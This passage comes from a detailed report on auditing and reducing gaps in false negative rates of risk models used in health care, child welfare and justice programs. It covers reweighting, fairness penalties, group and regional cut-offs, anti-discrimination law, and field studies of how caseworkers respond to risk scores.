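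Critics also object in principle to giving patients different scores for identical test results, a practice covered in WFSU News' *Race-adjusted medical test scores harm Black patients* (2026). KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* argues that race is a social and political category that corresponds poorly to genetic ancestry. A race adjustment also treats everyone in a group alike, including people who don't share the disadvantages that race is used to represent. A toolkit from DiMe, a digital medicine society, recommends using the most relevant evidence-based factors to tailor care instead of broad racial categories.

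People who would keep race in some tools reply that a group's risk can be higher for reasons missing from the records, so a model without race scores its members too low. Khor and colleagues attribute the differences in cancer recurrence to structural racism, and describe including race as a practical but short-term way to direct care to the people who need it. They also cite studies in which kidney equations without race underestimated kidney function more for Black patients than for White patients. Underestimating kidney function catches more kidney disease but can also lead doctors to treat people as sicker than they are.

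Much of the disagreement arises because race has opposite effects in different tools. In the old kidney equation, race made Black patients look healthier, so removing it reduced missed cases. In the models for cancer recurrence and low birth weight, race raised the predicted risk of Black patients, so removing it increased missed cases. A developer can't assume that a result from one tool applies to another, so it makes sense to fit the model with and without race and compare the missed cases and wrongful flags in each group.

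If including race improves a model, the developer should next look for the factors race stands in for, such as poor housing or missing medical history. Khor and colleagues note that researchers have sometimes replaced race with other factors without losing accuracy for any group. Until someone finds a replacement, there is a good case for keeping race in a health model if the law allows it, the outcome is measured reliably and the people the model flags get help.

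The case is much weaker in child protection. If an agency removes Black children more readily than White children at the same risk, a model trained on removals will use race to reproduce that difference. Its measured false negative rate for Black children would fall because it would flag more of those who were removed, but many of the extra flags could be for families whose children were safe.

### Separate models for each group

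Training a separate model for each group lets the weight of every input differ between groups. This should help when an input predicts the outcome differently across groups, but each model is then trained only on its own group's cases.

In the colorectal cancer study, separate models produced the most equal false negative rates, between 8.3% and 9.5%, though mostly by missing more White patients. They missed no fewer Black patients than the model that left race out, and overall AUC fell from 0.75 to 0.73. For Hispanic patients, the false negative rate fell from 12.0% to 8.3%, but their model flagged 86% of those whose cancer didn't return. Khor and colleagues blame the small groups. With only about 75 recurrences among Black patients, a model can't estimate many weights reliably.

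Brown and colleagues set a minimum group size of 3,080 births in the training data, following a common rule of thumb of 20 records for each of the model's 154 inputs. Only the White, Black and Hispanic groups were large enough. Even this rule is lenient, because the number of cases limits a model more than the number of records does. At the overall rate of low birth weight, 3,080 births would include about 280 cases, or fewer than two per input.

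Separate models raised accuracy for Black mothers from 51% to 68% but significantly lowered recall. The team tried six approaches meant to improve fairness. All six raised accuracy for Black mothers, but five lowered recall. The largest drop in recall, from 82.4% to 56.5%, came from choosing a separate cut-off for each group. By our calculation, the share of Black mothers flagged fell from about 58% to 28%. Flagging fewer mothers raised accuracy because most births are not low-weight.

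None of the approaches significantly changed AUC for any group. They changed how many mothers the model flagged, but there is no sign that they improved how it ranked mothers by risk. Brown and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the original model for a program that offers help, although they call that model unfair.

### When region-specific terms help

The simplest regional term is a constant that raises or lowers every score in a region. It helps if people with the same inputs have different risks in different regions, perhaps because one region has few doctors or a more dangerous drug supply. It can also correct for an office that records an input differently for everyone. It can't help the model find particular people whose records are missing, because it moves all the region's scores together.

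The Medicaid study used a constant for each state and data on social conditions in each county. These data have an advantage over a constant for each county because the model can use information from counties with similar conditions to estimate risk in a small county. Patel and colleagues leave separate models for each state to future research.

Whether a constant captures a real difference or noise depends mainly on the region's number of cases. When the event is rare, the 95% range for the constant's effect on risk is roughly a factor of e^(±1.96/√n), where n is the number of cases:

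| Cases in the region | Possible error in the region's scores |
|---|---|
| 25 | 32% too low to 48% too high |
| 100 | 18% too low to 22% too high |
| 400 | 9% too low to 10% too high |

If a region has only 25 cases, its constant could easily push people below the cut-off just because the region had a quiet year. Terms that let an input's weight vary by region need even more data. A model with 20 inputs and 19 offices would have 380 such terms, and about 19 of them would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance.

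Partial pooling, described earlier for regional error rates, can reduce this noise. The developer should then fit the model on earlier years, test it on a later year, and keep the regional terms only if they reduce missed cases at the same number of flags.

A regional term can pass that test and still be a bad idea. If one office removes children for less serious danger than another, a constant for that office will predict its removals well, but the higher scores will reflect the office's habits. The term will also be wrong once the office changes its practice.

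### Reweighting the training data

Reweighting makes some records count more than others when the developer fits the model. The version that Wong and colleagues tested comes from Kamiran and Calders. It gives each combination of group and outcome this weight:

weight = (people in the group × people with the outcome) / (all people × people in the group with the outcome)

Dividing the numerator by the total number of people gives the number who would have that combination of group and outcome if the outcome were equally common in every group. A hypothetical example has 1,000 people and 120 cases.

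| Constructed example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 800 | 200 |
| Cases | 80 (10%) | 40 (20%) |
| Weight for each case | 800 × 120 / (1,000 × 80) = 1.2 | 200 × 120 / (1,000 × 40) = 0.6 |
| Weight for each non-case | 800 × 880 / (1,000 × 720) = 0.98 | 200 × 880 / (1,000 × 160) = 1.1 |
| Weighted cases | 96 (12%) | 24 (12%) |

After weighting, both groups appear to have a base rate of 12%. The model will therefore tend to score group B lower than before and miss more of its cases.

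That helps only if the original difference was an error. If an agency overlooks many cases in one group, the group's recorded base rate is too low, and the formula gives its recorded cases extra weight. But the formula would also add weight if the group's risk were genuinely lower, so the developer needs separate evidence that cases are missing.

In the depression study, White patients were among the least likely to screen positive, so the formula gave more weight to their positive results. The gap in false negative rates went from 18.4 points in favor of minority patients to 1.8 points against them, and AUC fell by up to 0.026. Wong and colleagues warn that reweighting can create new bias against minority patients, even though the gap looks much smaller. They report gaps rather than each group's rate, so it isn't clear how much of the change came from catching more White patients and how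 much from missing more minority patients.

Weights can also address a shortage of examples by making a small group count as much as a large one without changing its base rate. Copying or dropping records has much the same effect. When Patel and colleagues dropped some of the White patients, the gap in recall between White and Hispanic patients narrowed. In Arkansas, copying records until each group had the same number of births did not significantly change recall for Black mothers, who already had more than 44,000 births in the data. Extra weight adds no new information, so it's most likely to help a group that has enough cases to learn from but is small compared with the rest.

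### A penalty on the gap

A developer normally fits a risk model by minimizing its log loss, a measure of how far the predicted risks are from what happened. A penalty adds the gap between groups to the quantity being minimized:

log loss + λ × (FNR for group A − FNR for group B)²

The number λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for a smaller gap. In a hypothetical example, one model has a log loss of 0.560 and a gap of 22 points, while another has a log loss of 0.565 and a gap of 5 points. With λ = 0.1, their totals are 0.5648 and 0.5653, so the more accurate model is preferred because it has the lower total. Raising λ to 0.2 changes the totals to 0.5697 and 0.5655, so the model with the smaller gap is preferred.

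The false negative rate is hard to minimize directly because it changes in jumps as people's scores cross the cut-off. Developers often replace it with a smooth quantity, such as the average of one minus the score among people who had the event. Calculating the penalty requires each person's group during training, but the finished model can score people without knowing their group.

Barmomanesh applied a penalty to the New Zealand model because it wrongly flagged Māori children about twice as often as other children and missed a larger share of cases among the others. The objective was:

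log loss + 0.03 × C₁² + 0.06 × (C₂² + C₃²)

C₁ compares the share of children flagged in the two groups, C₂ their false positive rates and C₃ their recall. Barmomanesh chose the two multipliers by trying values from 0 to 0.1. The target was the "80% rule", under which each ratio should be between 0.8 and 1.25. As printed, each C is the ratio minus 0.8, so squaring it would penalize perfect equality. Penalizing only ratios outside the target range would avoid this.

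| New Zealand model, 50% cut-off | Māori, original | Māori, with penalty | Other children, original | Other children, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 77.1% | 69.0% | 48.2% | 58.6% |
| False negative rate | 14.3% | 21.0% | 36.1% | 26.3% |
| False positive rate | 62.0% | 51.6% | 31.8% | 43.0% |

The gap in false negative rates fell from 21.8 to 5.3 percentage points, while AUC fell only from 0.719 to 0.712. The total share of children flagged hardly changed. By a rough calculation for the about 16,200 children in the test data, the new model missed about 390 more Māori children and 350 fewer others. It also wrongly flagged about 350 fewer Māori children and 390 more others.

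Barmomanesh considers this the best of the approaches tested. It's a reasonable choice if the main concern is unnecessary investigation of Māori families, but someone who thinks a flag mainly protects children would see it as taking protection from several hundred Māori children who later came to harm or official attention. The penalty also made calibration by ethnicity worse, so the same score no longer meant the same risk for Māori and other children. The original gap was at least partly due to different base rates, calculated at about 64% for Māori children and 51% for others, and a penalty can't change those rates.

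The 80% rule is also a loose standard for missed cases. A model with recall of 80% in one group and 64% in another just meets the rule, although it misses 20% of cases in the first group and 36% in the second. A developer who cares about missed cases should set a limit on the gap in false negative rates.

The penalty can also help or harm groups it doesn't target. Barmomanesh counted Pacific children among the "other" children during training, then checked their results separately. The false negative rate for Pacific children fell from 33% to 23%, but their false positive rate rose from 44% to 56%. The penalty also used a single cut-off of 50%, so if the agency later chooses a different one, the developer will have to measure the gap again and may need to refit the model.

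## Changing cut-offs and regional allocations

An agency can also close a gap without changing the model, by changing how many people it flags in each group. It moves each group's cut-off but still flags the highest-scoring people in that group first. This works for any score that ranks people, including ranks like Allegheny's. It suits programs in which a flag brings help rather than an investigation.

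### Finding the cut-offs

Rodolfa and colleagues wrote the following procedure for the Los Angeles model that picks 150 people for social service plans. It needs past data for which the agency knows the outcomes.

1. Sort the people in each group by score, highest first, and break ties at random.
2. Go down each list and write next to each person the share of the group's cases found so far. This is the recall the group would have if the cut-off came just below that person.
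3. Merge the lists and sort everyone by that recall figure, lowest first.
4. Count down the merged list until the places run out, and note how many of the people counted belong to each group.
5. In the next round of scoring, give each group that number of places and fill them with its highest scorers.

A group's recall never falls as the agency flags more of its members, so apart from ties, only one split of a fixed number of places gives equal recall. Step 5 carries over numbers of places instead of cut-off scores because scores drift over time, and a fixed cut-off score could flag more people than the agency can serve.

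Some methods rescale each group's scores and keep a single cut-off. Rodolfa and colleagues show that, when the agency knows everyone's group, this selects the same people as setting a different cut-off for each group. An agency that buys such an "adjusted score" is therefore still applying different cut-offs to the original scores.

The two regions from "Separating base rates from model failure" show what the procedure can cost. With 280 places and a national cut-off of 50%, everyone at 50% risk already has a place, so closing the gap means taking places from people at 50% risk in A and giving them to people at 20% risk in B. If the agency moves x places, recall is equal when

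(100 − 0.5x) / 200 = (40 + 0.2x) / 110

which gives an x of about 32.

| Constructed example | Places in A | Places in B | FNR in A | FNR in B | Cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National cut-off | 200 | 80 | 50% | 64% | 140 |
| Equal recall, same 280 places | 168 | 112 | 58% | 58% | 130 |
| Equal recall, 75 places added in B | 200 | 155 | 50% | 50% | 155 |

Moving the 32 places loses 16 cases in A and gains about 6 in B. The agency could also move only 16 places, which would halve the gap and lose a net 5 cases or so.

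Adding 75 places in B closes the gap without taking a place from anyone. It takes five extra places to catch each extra case, which may be more than the agency can afford. But if the agency has money for 75 more places anyway, it can put them all in B without catching fewer cases overall. The next people in line in both regions are at 20% risk, so the places would catch 15 cases however they were divided. The risks in real regions won't match so neatly. An agency planning to expand should compare its plan with the best use of the same number of places, since any larger program will catch more cases than a smaller one.

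The Los Angeles team offered prosecutors the same two options. Keeping 150 plans and equalizing recall across racial groups would have lowered precision from 72.7% to 70.7%, or from 109 correct flags to 106. Keeping everyone in the original 150 and adding people from the underserved groups would have required 218 plans.

The team also proposed giving groups with higher base rates proportionally higher recall, to help narrow existing gaps in how often people return to the justice system. This version would have required either 228 plans or, with 150 plans, the same two-point loss of precision. The choice mattered most for Black people, who would have received fewer plans under equal recall than under the original list, but a similar number under the proportional version. But the proportional version depends on recorded base rates, which also reflect how closely the police watch each group.

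### Where the rule comes from

The rule of equal recall, or equal opportunity, comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They define it as

Pr(flagged | event, group A) = Pr(flagged | event, group B)

Their examples are loans and jobs, where the "event" is something like repaying a loan and a flag means getting the loan. In a program that offers help, the event is whatever shows that a person needed it.

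Equalized odds is stricter than equal opportunity because it requires equal false positive rates as well as equal false negative rates. Meeting it usually means deciding some cases near the cut-off by lottery, and it limits performance in every group to what the model achieves in the group it ranks worst. Equal opportunity needs only one cut-off per group and no lottery.

Hardt and colleagues argue that such rules move the cost of a poor prediction from the people it concerns to the organization making the decision, which then has a reason to collect better data. Region C, which has the same people as region A but has lost half of its records, makes a good test of this argument. Suppose the agency has 300 places for A and C together:

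| Constructed example | Cases caught, records lost | Cases caught, records found |
|---|---|---|
| National cut-off | 150 | 150 |
| Equal recall | 129 | 150 |

With a national cut-off, the agency catches 150 cases whether or not it finds the records, because A and C together already have 300 people with a known risk of 50%. The missing records hurt only people in C. Under equal recall, the agency catches 21 fewer cases until it finds the records, which would give an agency that judges itself by total cases caught a reason to look for them.

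The rule can't show why a gap exists. Hardt and colleagues construct two situations that produce identical data on scores, groups and outcomes. In one, the best available score uses group membership as a shortcut, while in the other it uses only a relevant fact, such as income, that differs between the groups. Comparing error rates can't distinguish the two situations, though most people would object more to the first.

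### Tests on four programs

Rodolfa and colleagues tested group cut-offs on four problems. Three came from work with public agencies, and the fourth used public data from DonorsChoose, a website where teachers raise money for classroom supplies.

| Problem | Places | Groups compared | Base rate | Test periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County | 500 | White people and others | 12% | 10 |
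| Housing inspections, San Jose | 500 | Buildings in richer and poorer neighborhoods | 43% | 9 |
| School dropout, El Salvador | 10,000 | Students who are old for their grade and others | 25% | 5 |
| Classroom fundraising, DonorsChoose | 1,000 | Schools with more and fewer poor students | 24% | 10 |

For each test, the team chose the split of places using one period's data and applied it to the next period, as an agency would have to. Choosing and testing on the same data would have made the gaps look smaller than they would be in practice.

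Before the adjustment, recall differed between groups by 50% in Johnson County and by as much as 250% in El Salvador. The adjustment made recall nearly equal in most cases. In a separate comparison in Johnson County, recall was 40% to 100% higher for White people than for Black people before the adjustment and about equal after it. Precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four problems. Whether a one-point change is negligible depends on the size of the program, since one point is five people on the Johnson County list but 100 students in El Salvador.

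Results for Hispanic people in Johnson County varied more from period to period, probably because they made up only about 11% of the people scored. The team also tried picking the best model for each group separately. This did worse for Hispanic people, since a model that scores best on a small group may do so by chance. When the researchers resampled the data to increase the Hispanic share, the method no longer did worse once the share passed about 20%.

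In a follow-up, Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, compared group cut-offs with other methods on the same four problems:

- Removing the sensitive attribute from the inputs made the Johnson County gap slightly worse and had no effect in San Jose. It narrowed the other two gaps without closing them.
- None of six ways of resampling the training data gave equal recall in Johnson County or San Jose.
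- A limit on the gap in false negative rates during training narrowed three gaps slightly and widened the one in El Salvador.
- Picking the model with the smallest gap closed it for DonorsChoose, but lost almost half of the precision.

Only the methods with separate cut-offs consistently removed the gaps. Lamba and colleagues explain that the limit imposed during training applies at the model's usual decision boundary, while these programs set their cut-off by the number of places they have.

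The same group of researchers developed the adjustment and ran both studies, so independent tests would be valuable. They published their code, and anyone can repeat the DonorsChoose analysis.

### Why the cost varies

In the two-region example, equal recall lowers precision from 50% to 47% and loses 10 of 140 cases, a much bigger loss than in the four tests. The difference comes from who gains and who loses a place:

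cases lost = places moved × (risk of those who lose a place − risk of those who gain one)

In the example, the difference in risk is 30 points. If it were 5 points, moving 32 places would cost fewer than two cases.

That difference tends to be small when places are scarce. Suppose the agency has only 100 places for regions A and B, which together have 280 people at 50% risk. Giving about 65 places to A and 35 to B equalizes recall, and the agency can still fill every place with someone at 50% risk, so it still catches 50 cases. Equalizing recall doesn't reduce the number of cases caught until the agency has about 225 places, when everyone at 50% risk in region B already has one.

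The programs in the tests were short of places in the same way. El Salvador's 10,000 places could cover at most about 13% of the students who would drop out, whereas the 280 places in the example could cover 90% of the cases. Rodolfa and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis and expect larger losses in programs that can reach more of the people in need. In Johnson County, they found no loss at any list size they tried.

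They also expect a larger loss if the model ranks one group much less accurately than another. In Region C, an extreme example, equalising recall loses 21 of 150 cases. An agency shouldn't assume its own loss will be small because the published losses were. It can run the procedure on last year's data and count the cases it would have lost.

### Should agencies equalize at all?

Thoma and colleagues, who found the regional gaps in Scotland's SPARRA score, argue against removing them. A score built to have equal error rates would be worse at predicting emergency admissions, and they see no obvious benefit to the population's well-being. They also say that a doctor looking for the patients most likely to go to hospital should apply the same cut-off to everyone, because the score is well calibrated.

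Using a different cut-off for each group doesn't make the score worse, but it can reduce the number of cases caught. If the scores are accurate, a single cut-off catches as many cases as possible for a given number of places.

But when a miss denies someone help, it matters who is missed as well as how many cases are caught. Under the national cut-off, a person who is going to have the event has a 50% chance of getting a place in region A and a 36% chance in region B. If the place brings effective treatment, people with the same need have different chances of getting it because of where they live. An agency can reasonably decide to catch slightly fewer cases to even out those chances.

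This reply needs evidence that the help works, and works about equally well in both regions. Even then, equalizing the false negative rates moves places from people at 50% risk to people at 20% risk. With a difference that large, the agency should first try to add places or improve its data. When the people on either side of the cut-off have nearly the same risk, the agency has little reason not to equalize the rates.

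Critics also object that separate cut-offs treat people with similar risks differently. The Los Angeles team replies that choosing a fairer but less accurate model does this too, because some people lose places they would have got under the more accurate one. Separate cut-offs at least show how many places have moved and how many more cases the agency misses as a result.

### Equalizing a rate that is wrong

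The procedure equalizes recall for recorded cases. If the agency overlooks more cases in one region than in another, true recall can differ widely between them even when measured recall is the same.

Regions F and G, from the section on biased outcomes, each have 200 true cases, of which the model flags 100. G records far fewer of its missed cases than F does. Suppose the agency can catch one more case in F for every case it stops catching in G.

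| Constructed example | F, before | G, before | F, after | G, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cases flagged | 100 | 100 | 122 | 78 |
| Measured false negative rate | 36% | 18% | 26% | 26% |
| True false negative rate | 50% | 50% | 39% | 61% |

Region G seems to have fewer missed cases, so the procedure takes places away from it. This closes the measured gap of 18 points but creates a true gap of 22 points where there was none. The region that overlooks the most cases gets the least help, and next year's figures will not reveal the problem.

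The agency should therefore run the sensitivity analysis described earlier before it moves places between regions. If a plausible difference in recording would reverse the gap, adding places in the region that looks worse off is safer than taking them from the region that looks better off.

### What the law says about race

In the United States, a public agency that sets different cut-offs by race takes a serious legal risk. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection allows government to treat people differently by race only to serve a compelling interest, and only by means that closely fit that interest. The Supreme Court applied this test in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) and struck down race-conscious admissions at two universities. The Court said that, outside education, its precedents had recognized only two such interests: remedying specific, identified discrimination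 that broke the law, and preventing imminent dangers in prisons, such as a race riot. Reducing a gap in false negative rates doesn't obviously serve either interest.

Using race as a model input raises the same problem, because two people whose records differ only by race would get different scores. Calculating error rates by race is much safer, since it doesn't change how the agency treats anyone.

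Legal scholars disagree about whether an agency may adjust a model along racial lines after an audit. Much of the debate concerns *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven for discarding the results of a firefighter promotion exam because of the racial pattern in who passed. Rodolfa and colleagues report that some scholars think the ruling might prohibit any such adjustment. Others reply that the harm lay in taking back a benefit people had already earned, so an agency could still change a model for future decisions. *Ricci* was an employment case, and the dispute predates the 2023 ruling, which strengthened the case against race-based adjustments.

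List and colleagues reported in 2023 that the Veterans Health Administration would use its audit framework to compare ways of reducing bias in STORM, its opioid risk model. One option was to set separate high-risk cut-offs by race. STORM does not use race as an input.

Federal rules used to put some pressure on agencies to reduce racial gaps. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bars racial discrimination in programs that receive federal money, and departments had long applied it to policies with a disparate impact, meaning policies that disproportionately harm one group even if nobody intended it. That has changed quickly:

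- In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that opposed disparate-impact rules and asked agencies not to enforce them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Education Department removes key rules against discrimination*.
- In June 2026 the Transportation Department announced that it was rescinding its rules, as reported in Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026).
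- In July 2026 the Education Department removed a number of such provisions. Ma (2026), in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, reports that it will no longer treat a school policy that disproportionately harms one group as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional.
- The Department of Health and Human Services ended its use of the standard in a 2026 final rule, the subject of KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026).

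The health department's rule matters most for the models discussed here, because the department funds both Medicaid and state child welfare programs. A higher false negative rate for one racial group is now unlikely to lead to federal action under Title VI without evidence of intentional discrimination. State laws may still cover disparate impact. The rollback reduces federal pressure on US agencies to close a racial gap, but race-based cut-offs, the most direct way to close one, remain legally risky.

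EU data protection law restricts the use of data on racial or ethnic origin, which an audit for racial gaps needs. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception for developers of high-risk systems, which include many tools for public benefits and health care. They may use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if other data, such as synthetic or anonymized records, would not be adequate. They must limit access to the data, not pass it on, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The EU has since amended the Act, so an agency needs to check the current wording and start dates before relying on this exception.

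The exception helps an auditor more than an agency that wants race-specific cut-offs, because an auditor can delete the data after comparing error rates, while the agency would need everyone's race each time the model runs. EU equality law also bans direct and indirect racial discrimination in areas such as health care and social protection, although it lets countries adopt measures to compensate for disadvantages linked to race.

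In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. This duty concerns how they make decisions and doesn't require equal error rates, but it can require an audit. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached the duty by not doing enough to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. A public body that uses a risk model without checking who it misses could face a similar challenge.

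The same Act generally prohibits treating someone worse because of race, even for a good reason. But it allows "positive action", meaning proportionate steps to help a group overcome a disadvantage or meet its particular needs. An agency might defend a lower cut-off for an underserved group as positive action, but it would need good evidence of the disadvantage and a reason why milder measures wouldn't work. Adding places for that group would be easier to defend than taking places from other groups.

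### Cut-offs by region

Regional cut-offs are usually easier to defend legally than racial ones. US courts generally accept different treatment of different places if the government has a rational reason for it, and uneven need or staffing would normally qualify. Courts could apply the stricter test, however, if the government chose a region because of the race of the people who live there. Courts have not settled when a regional policy counts as racial. In 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to a selective Virginia high school that reserves places for students from each local middle school, which left in place an appeals court ruling for the school. In Britain and the EU, a regional cut-off that puts one racial group at a disadvantage could count as indirect discrimination unless the agency shows that it is a proportionate way to meet a legitimate aim.

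An agency should write down its reason for a regional cut-off before it looks at the racial effects. The reason should be one it would act on regardless of those effects, such as giving people in every district an equal chance of help.

Region is also more practical to use than race, because an agency nearly always knows which office handles a case, while race is often missing from the record. Many agencies already divide staff and budgets by office, so they have regional allocations even if no one has compared false negative rates across regions.

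Closing a regional gap can also close a racial one, but it does not always do so. In the first constructed example on race within region, the whole racial gap came from the difference between north and south. If the agency moves places between the regions until both have a false negative rate of 50%, both races will also have a rate of 50%, without the agency using anyone's race.

In the second example, the overall rates were equal at 50%, but Race A's rate was 12 points higher than Race B's within each region. The model missed about 44% of all cases in the north and 56% in the south. Suppose the agency again brings both regions to 50%, and each race's rate in a region changes by the same number of points. Race A, most of whose cases are in the north, would then have an overall rate of about 54%, and Race B 46%, so closing the regional gap would create a racial gap of 8 points. An agency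 should calculate the effect on each race before it changes a regional allocation, even if race played no part in the decision.

The procedure relies on each region's recorded cases, and small regions have few of them. If an agency recalculated its allocation every year from a few dozen cases, chance variation would keep moving places back and forth between regions. The agency can instead combine several years of data, or set one cut-off for a group of small regions with similar needs.

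## Checking the gap once staff use the model

Once a model is in use, an auditor needs the false negative rate for the whole process as well as the rate based only on scores. The score-based rate describes what would happen if staff followed the model exactly, which they rarely do. Staff may not act when someone scores above the cut-off, and they may help someone with a low score. For the whole process, a missed case is anyone who got no investigation, review or offer of help and later experienced the event.

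In this hypothetical example, the model works equally well in Regions H and J, but staff act on 90% of correct flags in Region H and 60% in Region J.

| Constructed example | Region H | Region J |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 100 | 100 |
| Cases the model flagged | 60 | 60 |
| Flagged cases staff acted on | 54 | 36 |
| Unflagged cases staff acted on | 10 | 10 |
| False negative rate, model alone | 40% | 40% |
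| False negative rate, whole process | 36% | 54% |

The 18-point gap comes entirely from how staff treat flags, so a better model wouldn't close it. An auditor can see this by sorting the misses by cause. In Region J, staff set aside a correct flag in 24 of the 54 missed cases, compared with 6 of 36 in Region H. Local rules can also cause misses, for example if staff must close low-scoring cases unless they find a reason not to.

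### Allegheny before and after the model

Rittenhouse and colleagues measured missed cases in Allegheny County before and after hotline staff began using its model in August 2016. They studied 79,725 referrals from January 2010 to September 2019, leaving out those the county must investigate by law. They counted a referral as Black if it listed at least one Black child, and as White if it listed at least one White child and no Black children.

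Staff normally see the score and make their own decision. If the score is above 17 and the household includes a child aged 16 or under, they see a high-risk notice instead of a number, and the default is to investigate unless a supervisor approves otherwise. In 2018 the county added a weaker default, a recommendation to screen out low-scoring households without young children.

Before the model was introduced, staff investigated Black referrals 10.9 percentage points more often than White ones. The gap narrowed by 3.3 points afterward. It fell sharply in the first year and then partly widened again, but among referrals scoring above 17 it narrowed by 6 points and stayed narrower. The default probably did more to narrow the gap than the score did.

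The table gives missed cases (screened-out referrals with a foster care placement within six months) as shares of all referrals.

| Missed cases in Allegheny | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| White referrals | 1.50% | 1.17% |
| Black referrals | 3.02% | 2.70% |
| Gap | 1.52 points | 1.53 points |
| Ratio, Black to White | 2.0 | 2.3 |

For every 10,000 referrals in each group, the county missed 33 fewer White cases and 32 fewer Black cases, so the absolute gap barely moved. The ratio rose because this was a 22% reduction for White cases but only an 11% reduction for Black cases. Judging by the published p-values, the rise in the ratio could easily be due to chance.

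The study doesn't give false negative rates, but its screening figures allow a rough estimate. The number of cases staff caught is the number of referrals they investigated minus the number they investigated without a placement.

| Allegheny, estimated | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caught cases, share of all referrals | 2.8% | 3.6% | 7.9% | 5.5% |
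| False negative rate | 35% | 25% | 28% | 33% |

By this estimate, the county went from missing a larger share of White cases to missing a larger share of Black ones. The rate rose for Black referrals because placements after an investigation fell faster than missed cases did. This could be an improvement. If the county stopped removing Black children who were safe at home, the earlier rate was too low because it counted those removals as correct catches. The rate would also rise if investigations brought help that made a removal unnecessary. But the change would be harmful if children who needed a placement no longer got one, and the study's results don't show which explanation is right.

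Missed cases have no control group, because staff can't screen out the referrals that the law requires them to investigate. But missed cases fell only among referrals scoring above 17, where the default applies, and stayed about the same at lower scores. A general change in the county is therefore a less likely explanation, and the model and its default probably reduced missed cases in both groups.

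The two authors who built the model still work with the county and disclose interests in a data analytics consulting company. An independent 2019 evaluation with a 17-month follow-up also suggested that decisions had become more accurate, particularly for White children, though Rittenhouse and colleagues note that it had limited statistical power.

### What staff do with a score

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyzes transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, at which teams discussed 207 referrals. Only some of the teams could see the model's score, which they were supposed to look at after their first discussion and before making a final decision.

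The teams paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly ignored those in the middle. One caseworker said of a score of 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." When a score conflicted with their view, they usually explained it away. A high score changed the decision in only two cases, and in both the team had planned to take no further action. Scores and decisions were not significantly associated across the referrals.

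Some of the teams' reasons for overriding the model were sound. The model didn't use the current allegation, so a child with a fresh injury and no family history could get a very low score. Staff would investigate anyway, which catches cases the model misses. In another case, a team screened out a referral with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the family's earlier problems. That kind of override can create new misses. Some referrals that arrived after 5 pm never got a score.

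The recordings come from one county soon after it introduced the model, which it has since updated. They still show why an auditor can't assume that a score above the cut-off leads to action.

Staff can sometimes correct a model's mistakes. Earlier research cited by Rittenhouse and colleagues found that when a technical fault in Allegheny produced some wrong scores, staff were less likely to follow them. But in Queensland, Jenkins and Tilbury found that practitioners' discretion did not correct the tool's unfairness to Indigenous children.

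*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of a child abuse hotline, found that, at the same score, senior workers were far more likely than junior workers to send a referral for investigation. An office with many new staff could therefore miss more cases than another office using the same model. An auditor should compare how often staff act on similar scores by race, office and length of service.

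### Trials and other field studies

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial covering 4,681 children in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. The trial randomized, by household, whether the team screening a referral could see the model's score. The team didn't have to use the score, and no score triggered a default decision.

Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records from the whole state, so their results didn't depend on the agency's own decisions. They started counting 30 days after the referral, because an investigation can lead to medical care. Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries, although this result narrowly missed the usual 5% significance level. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit also fell by a statistically significant amount.

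The closest measure to missed cases is harm among children whom the teams screened out. This harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when teams could see the scores, a difference significant only at the 10% level. The teams didn't investigate more families overall, or more high-scoring families. They seem to have become better at choosing which families to investigate by combining the family's history with the new allegation. Auditors who assumed the teams would follow a cut-off would have missed this benefit.

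The trial provides little evidence about the racial gap because only about 170 of the children were Black. Estimated differences in harm between groups shrank, but the changes weren't statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result because of an error in how the statistical software combined the groups.

A second trial, in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, covered 4,752 referrals over 14 months. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports that giving supervisors the score led to more services and foster care placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and to fewer later maltreatment referrals. It found no evidence that giving supervisors the score widened racial disparities.

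The broadest study, *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024), covers more than a million investigations in 121 counties in eight states. It compares similar investigations from the year before and the year after each county adopted a model. These counties used the models during investigations instead of at the hotline.

| Change after adoption, percentage points | Investigations that confirmed maltreatment | Children with another confirmation within 12 months |
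|---|---|---|
| White children | −0.5 (not significant) | +0.3 (not significant) |
| Black children | −0.8 | +1.6 |
| Hispanic children | −1.2 | +1.7 |

An auditor would expect this pattern, with fewer confirmations at first and more later, if investigators had started to dismiss more real cases involving Black and Hispanic children. But Eiermann didn't measure false negatives, and urges caution about the later confirmations because of the results of placebo tests, which repeat the analysis with a false adoption date. The pattern is a good reason to check these counties for missed cases, but it doesn't establish that missed cases increased.

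The effects also differed between counties, and neither poverty nor workload explained why. Eiermann suggests that caseworkers in different counties may use the scores differently. A good result in one region is therefore weak evidence of what will happen in another.

### When help hides the cases it prevents

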